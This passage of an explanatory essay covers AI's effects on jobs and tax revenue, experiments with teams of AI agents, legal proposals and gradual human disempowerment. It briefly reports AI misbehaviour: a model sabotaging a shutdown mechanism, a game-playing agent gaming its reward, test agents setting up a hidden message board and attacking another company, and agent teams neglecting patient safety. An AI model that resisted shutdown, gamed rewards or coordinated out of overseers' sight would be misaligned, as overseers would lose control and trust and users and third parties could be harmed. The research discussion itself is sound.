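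Canadian evidence suggests a smaller role for AI. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not a job was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for younger workers, but also for people without a bachelor's degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The second result is hard to explain if AI mainly replaces knowledge gained through formal education.

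A later Statistics Canada study looked at hiring directly and found little sign that AI explained the decline among young people (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found the weakness concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 per cent by mid-2026, and attributes part of it to a slowing economy. Few teenagers hold the office jobs that language models do best. Still, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, while rates of leaving or losing a job stayed about equal between the two. AI could be a minor cause of the overall Canadian decline and a larger one in a few occupations.

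All this evidence is compatible with AI having reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations. None of it shows that AI has reduced total employment.

### A smaller labour share and tax revenue

Governments often tax work more heavily than capital, so a shift of income from workers to owners can reduce revenue even if nobody's tax rate changes. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. With a labour share of 60 per cent, it collects

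0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 15% = 24% of output.

If the labour share falls to 30 per cent, it collects

0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 15% = 19.5% of output.

Since 24 / 19.5 is about 1.23, output must rise by about 23 per cent to keep revenue level.

Automation might easily deliver that. In the invented economy above, output rose by 87 per cent with the same fall in the labour share. Revenue would grow by 52 per cent, while the wage fell by 6 per cent. With three machines per worker instead of ten, output would grow by 31 per cent and revenue by 6 per cent, while the wage would fall by 35 per cent. Tax revenue can therefore rise even when most workers become worse off. But the government would have more people to support, and public services may cost more as the economy grows.

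A more realistic calculation for the United States gives a similar result. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a scenario in which AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. It estimates a tax rate of about 10 per cent on new investments that earn an ordinary return and about 28 per cent on existing assets and exceptional profits. An equal mix of the two, less an allowance for evasion, comes to 15 per cent, which is below the average federal rate of 25.9 per cent on the richest fifth.

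Even in the scenario that is worst for workers, federal debt after thirty years would be lower than in official projections by 49 per cent of GDP, the country's yearly output. If labour shared in the extra income, the reduction would be 94 per cent of GDP. Dynan and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may be illusory, because the projections let many kinds of spending grow more slowly than GDP, which Congress has generally not allowed.

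Raising taxes on work would help only up to a point. In the simple example, the government could restore revenue to 24 per cent by taxing labour at 45 per cent. If the labour share fell to 10 per cent, it would need a rate of 105 per cent, which is impossible.

### Taxing consumption, capital or AI

Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing consumption. Suppose someone has $125 and faces a 25 per cent tax on purchases. They can buy $100 of goods today, or save the money at 4 per cent interest and buy $104 of goods next year. The tax takes a fifth of their purchasing power but leaves the reward for waiting at 4 per cent. A 25 per cent tax on the interest would cut that reward to 3 per cent, and people would save and invest less.

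A consumption tax also raises money from income that a wage tax misses, because capital owners pay it when they spend their profits or existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that it would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent to replace all American taxes. The usual objection is that it takes a larger share of poorer people's income, because they spend a larger share of it. Paying everyone an equal sum from the proceeds would offset that. Evasion is a harder problem and becomes more tempting as the rate rises, which is why Korinek and Lockwood would supplement the consumption tax with taxes on capital income.

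Growiec and colleagues put more weight on capital. They conclude that lasting reductions in inequality require spreading either the ownership of capital or the income from it, and that a consumption tax narrows income gaps less than a tax on capital. The disagreement comes partly from what each side measures. Growiec's team compare people's incomes and leave open how taxes change saving. Korinek and Lockwood look at what people eventually spend, and count the investment that a capital tax would discourage. Capital can also move abroad, so a country that taxed it when others did not would collect less than it expected.

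In the simple example, a capital rate of 21.4 per cent would bring revenue back to 24 per cent of output if nobody changed their behaviour. An increase of that size would not require a new kind of tax. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal to raise the existing income and corporate rates and end a rule that lets heirs escape tax on gains made before they inherited.

Korinek and Lockwood sort proposals to tax AI directly by what the government would be taxing. A tax on computing hardware or robots is a tax on capital, and it mainly discourages useful investment as long as people still do most of the consuming. A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, can work like a consumption tax if it applies only to final customers. If factories pay it too, they will avoid AI even where it would make their products cheaper.

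Growiec and colleagues doubt that a token tax would raise much for long. They expect AI software to become so plentiful that its owners earn a shrinking share of income, while computers and robots stay scarce. The tax would then fall on the part of the AI economy that earns the least. Their argument depends on competition or abundance driving down the price of AI services, and a few dominant companies might keep that price high.

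Shared ownership gives people a claim on profits in advance. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a country, could buy shares and pay out the returns. Under "universal basic capital", each person would hold a stake directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare such stakes to insurance because they earn a lot if AI transforms the economy and little if it falls short of expectations. Companies also find it easier to avoid taxes than to avoid paying shareholders. But a government that borrowed to buy shares would be risking public money. Growiec and colleagues also argue that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

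Many of these remedies work without anyone deciding what counts as AI:

| Remedy | Needs a definition of AI? |
|---|---|
| Tax on consumption | No |
| Higher tax on all capital income | No |
| Tax on land or energy | No |
| Public fund that holds shares in all kinds of companies | No |
| Wage insurance for anyone laid off | No |
| Tax on tokens | Yes, of an AI service and of its final use |
| Tax on computing hardware | Yes, unless it covers every computer |
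| Tax on robots | Yes, of a robot |
| Public fund built from a levy on AI companies | Yes, of an AI company |
| Wage insurance for workers displaced by AI | Yes, and proof of why each job ended |

### Why taxable AI is hard to define

Developers decide how to cut text into tokens. If one model uses 1,000 tokens for an answer and another uses 700, a tax per token raises 30 per cent less from the second model for the same work. Developers would soon switch to longer tokens. A tax on the price of the service avoids this problem, but a company that runs its own model internally doesn't sell the service, so there is no price to tax.

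Hardware is easier to count, but the chips that run language models also run weather forecasts and video games, so a tax on all of them would affect much more than AI. Exempting other uses would require inspectors to know what each data centre is computing. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal that Growiec and colleagues discuss, would have governments cap the total number of robots and AI computers and sell permits for them before they are built. This would make it harder for buyers to hide their equipment, but officials would still have to decide which machines need a permit.

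A levy on AI companies would need a rule for firms such as a bank that uses AI for a third of its work. Dynan and colleagues call defining an AI firm, or calculating what part of a firm's profit comes from AI, a "daunting challenge". A narrow definition would exempt large users of AI, and a broad one would soon cover most of the economy.

A tax on learning systems would not have applied to the Robodebt program, whose software did not learn, even though workers lose the same wages whether or not the software that displaces them learns. Extending the tax to all automation would cover spreadsheets and washing machines.

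The most ambitious idea is to tax technologies that replace workers but not those that help them, so that companies develop more of the helpful kind. Korinek and Lockwood credit it to work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data show that the distinction can be drawn roughly for research, but the same chatbot may replace one employee and help the next. Claude also sorted the conversations in those data, and a tax authority could hardly use a company's own product to calculate that company's tax.

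Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, would be similarly difficult to limit to jobs lost to AI. An official would have to decide whether AI caused each applicant's job loss, when economists with millions of payroll records have not settled how far AI is causing job losses nationally. Dynan and colleagues suggest relying on signs such as mass layoffs or declining employment in an occupation, which officials can observe whatever the cause. The hiring evidence shows a gap in this plan, though, because insurance for people who lose their jobs doesn't help graduates who never found one.

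### How far this is work for economists

Shah and Kovarik agreed that unemployment was not a problem for AI researchers to solve. Wyonch (2026), writing for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, likewise advises treating the unequal effects on workers as a labour market challenge, "not an AI problem", and recommends more training for people early in their careers.

This seems right for the remedies that need no definition of AI. Nobody has to understand a neural network to design a consumption tax or wage insurance, and neither measure changes how AI systems work. Lost wages and lost revenue are therefore mostly not AI problems by either the expertise test or the remedy test. The main exception is taxes meant to change which technologies companies build.

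But economists cannot tell which remedy a country will need without some facts about AI. The most important is whether any essential tasks will remain that only people can do. The two models above make opposite forecasts for wages at high levels of automation, largely because they treat these tasks differently, and tax theory cannot show which is right. Economists also need to know whether hardware or software will be scarce, since that determines whether a tax on computers or on tokens would raise money. Finally, they need to know how fast AI is taking over tasks in practice, rather than how many it could do in principle.

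Standard models often leave out the cost of checking AI's work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result is limited by human time. Suppose a worker does a task for $100 and an AI system does it for $1. If an expert can check the result for $20, the firm saves $79. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the firm saves nothing unless it skips the check. It may then do so and leave customers or the public to bear the errors. An economist who looked only at the $1 would overestimate how many jobs AI can safely replace and how safe the automated work is.

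Entry-level hiring has fallen, which may lead to a shortage of people who can check AI's work. People learn to judge work by first doing it, so Catalini and colleagues expect firms that stop hiring juniors to run short of experienced reviewers. An individual firm has little reason to prevent this, because a junior it trains may leave for a competitor. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government might subsidise junior jobs if AI makes them unprofitable. The value of such a subsidy depends on whether AI systems will still need human reviewers in ten or fifteen years. Economists would have to ask the people who build and test the systems about that.

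## Organisations and markets made up of AI agents

A firm that stops hiring juniors may give their work to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers already run these agents in teams, with one agent assigning work to the others. Experiments on these teams can now test Dennis's argument that laws and norms alone would not make a society of AIs work.

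### What human institutions rely on

Companies, courts and markets depend on people who fear sanctions, care about their reputation, keep the same identity, share norms and judge for themselves. All of this changes when an operator can copy an agent, reset it or run hundreds of agents from one model.

An accountant who falsifies the books may lose a licence and an income, but an AI agent has neither to lose. Its operator can shut it down, but that threat deters only an agent with some reason to avoid shutdown, and such an agent may also resist legitimate control. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a test in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

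Reputation requires other people to remember who did what. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose. An operator can also erase an agent's memory or replace the agent with a copy that has a clean record. Still, a customer cheated by one copy learns something about all of them, so the most useful record is of the model and its operator. Keeping that record requires a stable identity, which agents mostly lack.

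Copying can also help agents cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's code, and it cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. Two copies of this program will cooperate, and neither side gains by switching to a cheating program, because the other would then cheat too. Hadfield and Koh point out that people cannot commit themselves in this way. But today's agents run on networks with billions of parameters, and nobody can read those as easily as a one-line rule.

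Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human norms. Anthropic found that all its models understood, for example, that agreement among sources is not proof, but they tended not to act on that knowledge without prompting.

The biggest loss in organisations made up of AI agents may be independent judgement. If three reviewers each miss one fault in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand, but three copies of an AI agent with the same blind spots will still miss one in ten.

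### When every agent judges alike

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents running on one GPT model choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. The trip took 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 if everyone used the same one, so an even split gave everyone 60. When a message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would see the same message and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96 per cent of the agents avoided the recommended road.

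With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from about 95 minutes to 26. Few agents switched, and none of the ten populations escaped the jam in runs extended to 100 rounds. If the agents had chosen roads by coin toss, their trips would have averaged under 61 minutes.

Twelve groups of 20 people, some of whom got the same warning, stayed close to an even split between the roads. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. If those agents had been driving for customers, the customers would have had longer trips because of the agents' conformity. Claude and Gemini models shifted in the same direction as the GPT model but did not converge on one road, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

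The problem can be reduced without retraining the agents. In groups of 20, trips averaged 65 minutes when only five agents got the warning and the rest saw the previous travel times. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a similar remedy on groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between services. Giving each agent a different random number, instead of one number for the whole group, reduced the waste. Both remedies require someone to control what all the agents see, which is easier inside a company than on public roads.

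Groups also need members to share what only they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions such as whom to hire. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts each known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on other models. Human groups have the same weakness, but in this test switching to Mythos 5 removed most of it.

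### Teams in which safety is nobody's job

People in a group often leave a problem for somebody else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Darley and Latané (1968) studied it among bystanders to emergencies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of Claude agents.

In the main experiment, either one agent or a team of agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and the manager gave each coder one part of the program. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

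Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 a patient.

Staying within $1,000 meant treating at most 14 patients, so the software would miss at least half the cases. The experiment measured both how well the agents could program and how they traded lives against money.

Teams of agents gave up more lives than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the team caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on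 a different task.

To find the reason, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, whether any had noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to about 4 after controlling for those three behaviours. This is fairly strong evidence of diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task, although the behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

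Several remedies familiar to human managers did little. Code reviews did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably help either. Perhaps reviewers running on the same model overlooked the same things, but the experiment did not test this.

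In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to the single agent's level. Having a safety lead made testing and fixing more common. The specification had no such effect and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. In a further experiment on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap between the two.

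Making one person answerable for safety is an old idea, and here it took a few sentences of instructions that a manager who knows nothing about neural networks could write. But that manager could not have known beforehand that a safety lead would work and peer review would not. In Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents built a fantasy game, and making one of them chief executive hardly mattered because the games were bad either way. A title may achieve little unless the agent is also given a specific problem to solve.

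### Agents that work for different people

The coders in a team share a goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users want different things from the same limited resource. Across 77 scenarios, it compared one coordinator serving all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The figures below are for teams whose agents could exchange messages and all ran on Claude Opus 5.

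| What the users share | Coordinator | One agent per user | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% of the best possible result | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Test machines before a software release | 92% of the best possible result | 81% | Telling agents the order of priority |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled properly | 71% | Strict booking rules |
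| A group order or booking | About twice the team's success rate | About half the coordinator's | Blocking payment until the agent has read its messages |

With the computing budget, a smaller share of agents took part as the group grew. On Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents in groups of four acted at least once, compared with 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Adding a lead that ranked the jobs made up for this. Claude teams of four or eight with such a lead outperformed the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

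Putting one agent in charge of payment made almost no difference to group orders. When researchers reran failed cases this way, Opus 5 teams honoured the user's request 47 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent in a plain rerun. The paying agent had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view before paying in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Software that blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages raised the success rate to 73 per cent. An ordinary programmer could have made that change to the ordering platform.

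More communication did not always help. In the clinic runs where both setups were tried, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those that could. The agents without messaging still had access to shared patient notes.

Paliskara and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues did not run the same tasks with human teams. Sixteen human researchers sharing one computing budget might also squabble or hang back, so these results don't show whether the failures pass the cause test. Ezaki and colleagues did include people, so their evidence that people and agents differ is more convincing.

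The best support for Dennis comes from an Anthropic experiment based on a conflict the company had seen in real use. Three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. They soon assumed sabotage and began locking one another out. Anthropic kept the task and rules the same and changed only the model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first won by force. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

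### A market of buyers and sellers

Markets need less agreement than teams do, because buyers can simply go elsewhere. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested how well agents do this in a market simulated at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or contractors, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's benefit is

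value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal normally costs $20, the right meal at $18 is worth 40 − 18 = $22 to the customer. A cheaper order without the outdoor seating the customer asked for, at $15, is worth −$15.

When the market showed each agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. Results were worse when agents had to search for themselves, and longer lists made them worse still. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit was lower by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models tended to accept the first proposal, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. The businesses and customers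 were invented and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures probably do not apply to current agents.

A preference for early offers would matter less if only a few careless shoppers had it. Hadfield and Koh explain that prices can still reflect what people want when purchasing agents make mistakes, provided each customer has little effect on prices and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if thousands of customers use the same model, their agents' mistakes may all favour the same sellers, and businesses would then invest in speed rather than better food.

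Developers could train the habit out of the agents. The marketplace could also hold all proposals until a deadline and show them together in random order, a kind of market design familiar to economists. Neither change would stop sellers' agents from learning to keep prices high.

### Contracts with gaps

Long before these experiments, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) asked what AI researchers could learn from the way people delegate work. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, they compared an employment contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour.

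No contract covers everything, because the parties fail to foresee some events, find others too costly to write down, and leave out what no court could verify. People who design rewards for AI systems face the same limits. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program went in circles collecting points from targets without finishing the race.

In the paper's main example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not mention vases. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it. Her written contract does not mention vases either, but courts and customs supply the missing term, and she knows that if she broke the vase she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

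Some economic advice applies directly to AI agents. Paying teachers by test scores can draw effort away from teaching that tests do not measure, so a weaker incentive may work better. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may need to reward a self-driving car less for speed than they could, because cooperation with other drivers is harder to score.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system and its designers come into conflict as soon as the system's reward departs from what the designers want. They accept that the system differs from a worker, who has interests of her own, because it gets its goals from its designers.

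The sepsis teams had a gap of this kind. The manager assigned each coder one part of the program, and the coders mostly kept to their own parts. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that operators often want agents to stay within their instructions. An agent that rewrote others' work whenever it saw fit would be dangerous too. The safety lead solved the problem by adding the missing term to one agent's job.

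Hadfield, Hadfield-Menell and Trivedi propose a more general solution, which they call normative competence, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A competent agent would notice when others sanction it, work out which action caused the sanction and behave differently afterwards. They favour this over a fixed list of values because norms vary between groups and change over time. They also call for institutions that settle what is allowed and work fast enough for AI systems to consult. Normative competence would require changing the agents themselves, and it is still a research agenda.

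### What lawyers can build

Gillian Hadfield has also proposed changes that leave the agents mostly as they are. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she argues that debates about AI rules neglect the institutions needed to make and enforce those rules.

One proposal is a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, training data, testing methods and known risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard to register. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could stop most business use by suspending the registration.

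Someone cheated by an AI agent must find out whom to sue. Companies solve this problem by registering a name and an address where a court can reach them. A law could likewise create a register that links each agent to a person or company liable for what it does. Hadfield thinks that if agents became very independent, the law might instead treat them as legal persons, able to own property and to sue and be sued. They would then need assets or insurance to pay claims.

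Hadfield's third proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a market in regulation. The government would set a target, such as an accident rate for driverless cars, and license several private regulators to work out the technical requirements. Each AI company would have to sign up with one. Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, but a regulator whose clients missed the target could lose its licence and all its business. This threat should work better for common harms than for rare disasters, since a lax regulator could keep its licence for years before a disaster happened.

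Lawyers and legislators can write most of these rules, including who must register, who pays and who has to check. Software engineers would have to make registrations easy to verify, possibly every time a customer uses a model. They would also have to settle what a registration covers after an operator copies an agent or changes the model behind it. Otherwise an operator could get around a revocation by starting the same agent under a new name.

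None of this requires agents to fear punishment, as long as the law punishes their owners. An owner who has to pay for damage has a reason to appoint a safety lead or buy a better model. Dennis's argument is stronger where no owner can step in quickly enough, or where all the available agents share a fault. In those cases, owners can demand better agents, but only AI researchers can build them.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

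Simulated groups may be poor guides to real ones. The agents in these experiments usually ran on a single model and began with similar instructions. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. That should reduce conformity, but it might also make conflicts harder to settle. If the agents' owners don't know each other, there may be nobody who can appoint a lead.

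The AI Village is somewhere between a simulation and real use. Kozobarich follows this long-running project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents share a goal, have their own computers and memory files, and communicate by group chat and email.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses three real incidents that also involved groups of agents. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board and attacked another company, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Anthropic agents in a British government test also coordinated, through public code repositories. In the third case, hackers used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and passed them to other Claude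 agents.

The first two incidents began in tests, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring, so they are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen in ordinary business. But the OpenAI agents joined in something they should have left alone, a danger that the sepsis experiment could not show. The sepsis teams failed because agents kept to their own tasks. Training agents to take more responsibility for the group could make them more likely to join in when they shouldn't. The espionage case is more like the sepsis experiment, because each agent saw only its own part of the work.

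Developers rarely look for either failure before releasing a model. According to Anderson, developers' published safety reports contain almost no tests of groups of agents, apart from one business simulation and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5.

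## Automation of the whole economy and the state

Even if every team of agents worked safely and did just what its owner wanted, people in general could lose influence over the companies and governments that used the agents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system seizing power or suddenly becoming more capable. The title refers to a slow and possibly permanent loss of people's ability to command resources and influence outcomes.

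### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people deliberately control them through votes, boycotts and strikes. They think it may matter more that these institutions depend on people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can neglect people completely and survive. This protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

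In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and they can afford it mostly because they earn wages themselves. If machines did all that work, most people would lose their wages and, unless other income replaced them, much of their influence over what firms produce. Unions would lose leverage too, because an employer could respond to a strike by running more copies of an AI system.

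Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues see "rentier" states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as a partial preview of governments without that need. Such a government can do without broad taxation and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Taxes on AI companies might have a similar effect. At the tax rates in the earlier example, if labour's share of income fell from 60 to 10 per cent, the share of tax revenue that comes from workers would fall from 75 to 18 per cent.

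Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and army, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove that risk, and automated surveillance could stop protests before they grew.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and spread material themselves. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so the case is only weak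 evidence that harmful ideas could thrive without human believers.

These changes can happen without anyone intending them. A firm that insists on human review of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human analysts and soldiers may fear falling behind its rivals. Employers must also pay social security contributions and meet safety rules for people, but have few such obligations for software. Expectations can speed up automation too. A student who expects AI to take over accounting has less reason to study it, and a shortage of accountants then gives firms another reason to automate.

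### How small losses add up

A government might protect people whom the economy no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power also influences governments. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes.

If wages disappeared and the state paid everyone an income from taxes on AI companies, people would have enough to live on, but they would depend more on the state, which would need them less. Perrier (2026) makes a related formal argument in *Post-AGI Economies*. In standard welfare economics, a government can in principle achieve any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. Perrier argues that this may fail if people lose rights over their own lives that money could not replace.

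Specialists in a single field could easily miss the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that four groups can each stop an abusive government policy by refusing to cooperate: workers who strike, taxpayers who withhold money, officials who will not process the paperwork and soldiers who will not enforce the order. Each group has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

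1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 94 per cent.

An expert who studied only the automation of the army would find that the chance fell by about 6 points, to 88 per cent. Experts on the other three groups would each find the same. Their four estimates add up to a loss of 25 points, but if automation removed all four checks, the chance would fall by 94 points, to zero. Removing the first check lowers the chance by only 6 points, while removing the last lowers it by 50, so the early stages of automation would look harmless to all four experts.

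Tests of individual AI systems would not detect gradual disempowerment either, since it could happen even if every system were directly aligned. It still passes the cause test, because it would not happen if people kept doing the work.

### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Growth can hide the relative kind. Suppose people account for all spending today, their spending grows by 3 per cent a year, and total output grows by 10 per cent a year. After 20 years,

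people's share of output = 1.03^20 / 1.10^20 ≈ 1.81 / 6.73 ≈ 27 per cent.

People would be spending 81 per cent more than before, so they might see nothing wrong. AI systems would buy the other 73 per cent of output for purposes of little use to people, such as computing centres that mainly served other AI systems.

Other growth rates give quite different results:

| Yearly growth of output | Yearly growth of people's spending | People's spending after 20 years | People's share of output |
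|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1.81 times today's | 27% |
| 10% | 8% | 4.66 times today's | 69% |
| 4% | 3% | 1.81 times today's | 82% |
| 3% | 0% | unchanged | 55% |

The gap between the two growth rates matters most. In the first row, it halves people's share about every ten and a half years. The share can also fall a long way in a slow-growing economy, as the last row shows.

The starting point of 100 per cent is a simplification because it treats investment and government purchases as spending on people's behalf, which they mostly are today. If only consumer spending counted, people's share would start at about 70 per cent and end at 19.

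The most questionable assumption is that people's spending lags behind for 20 years. If people own the AI companies, they can pay themselves larger dividends, and the gap narrows. If they chose to reinvest the profits instead, their low share of spending would reflect thrift, not a loss of control. The falling share is alarming only if people could not raise it when they wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect people for long. They cite Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position.

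When people's share of the economy shrinks, they can end up with less of anything in fixed supply. In the first example, if every buyer, human or AI, spent the same fraction of its budget on land, people would end up with 27 per cent of the land, although they could afford more of most other things. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition for land, energy and raw materials to be one way people could become poor in a rich economy. A law that reserved land for homes and farms would prevent this, as long as people still had enough influence to pass it and keep it in force.

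### Whether withdrawing labour protected people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish gradual disempowerment from earlier failures of states and markets. They accept that long before AI, governments seized property and carried out genocides, and markets traded in human beings, but they argue that those states and markets still needed people. This need left people some influence, and a system that could not meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

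History supports this reply only in part. Slave owners depended entirely on the people they enslaved, yet controlled them by force. Needing people's labour gives a ruler a reason to control them as well as to treat them well. Staff objections and resignations also failed to stop Robodebt. If many offices are already effectively automated, as Kovarik argued, replacing their staff with software removes a protection that seldom worked.

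But refusal can matter even if it is rare. A ruler who suspects that soldiers would not fire on a crowd may never give the order. Kovarik also thought that people are more likely to break a rule when they believe the stakes are high, which would make refusal a weak check on false debts but a stronger one on massacres. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore more convincing about armies and police than about ordinary administration.

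Pensioners have no labour to withdraw, but rich democracies still pay them large sums, partly because they vote and partly because workers expect to grow old. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Rights can apparently outlast a government's dependence on its citizens, which may have helped create them. In both examples, though, most working-age adults still work, pay tax and staff the state, and no country has yet tried to preserve its people's rights when hardly anyone does these things.

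### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect much more continuity. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They also expect people to stay in charge and to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI.

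Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that the thesis does not depend on slow progress in AI. Most benefits and harms arise when people use a system, so firms, regulators and courts have many chances to influence the outcome. Some limits lie outside the technology, so a better model cannot remove them. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

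The guide also warns against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, 11 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12 per cent did in 2024. These numbers are out of date, but they show how far use can lag behind access.

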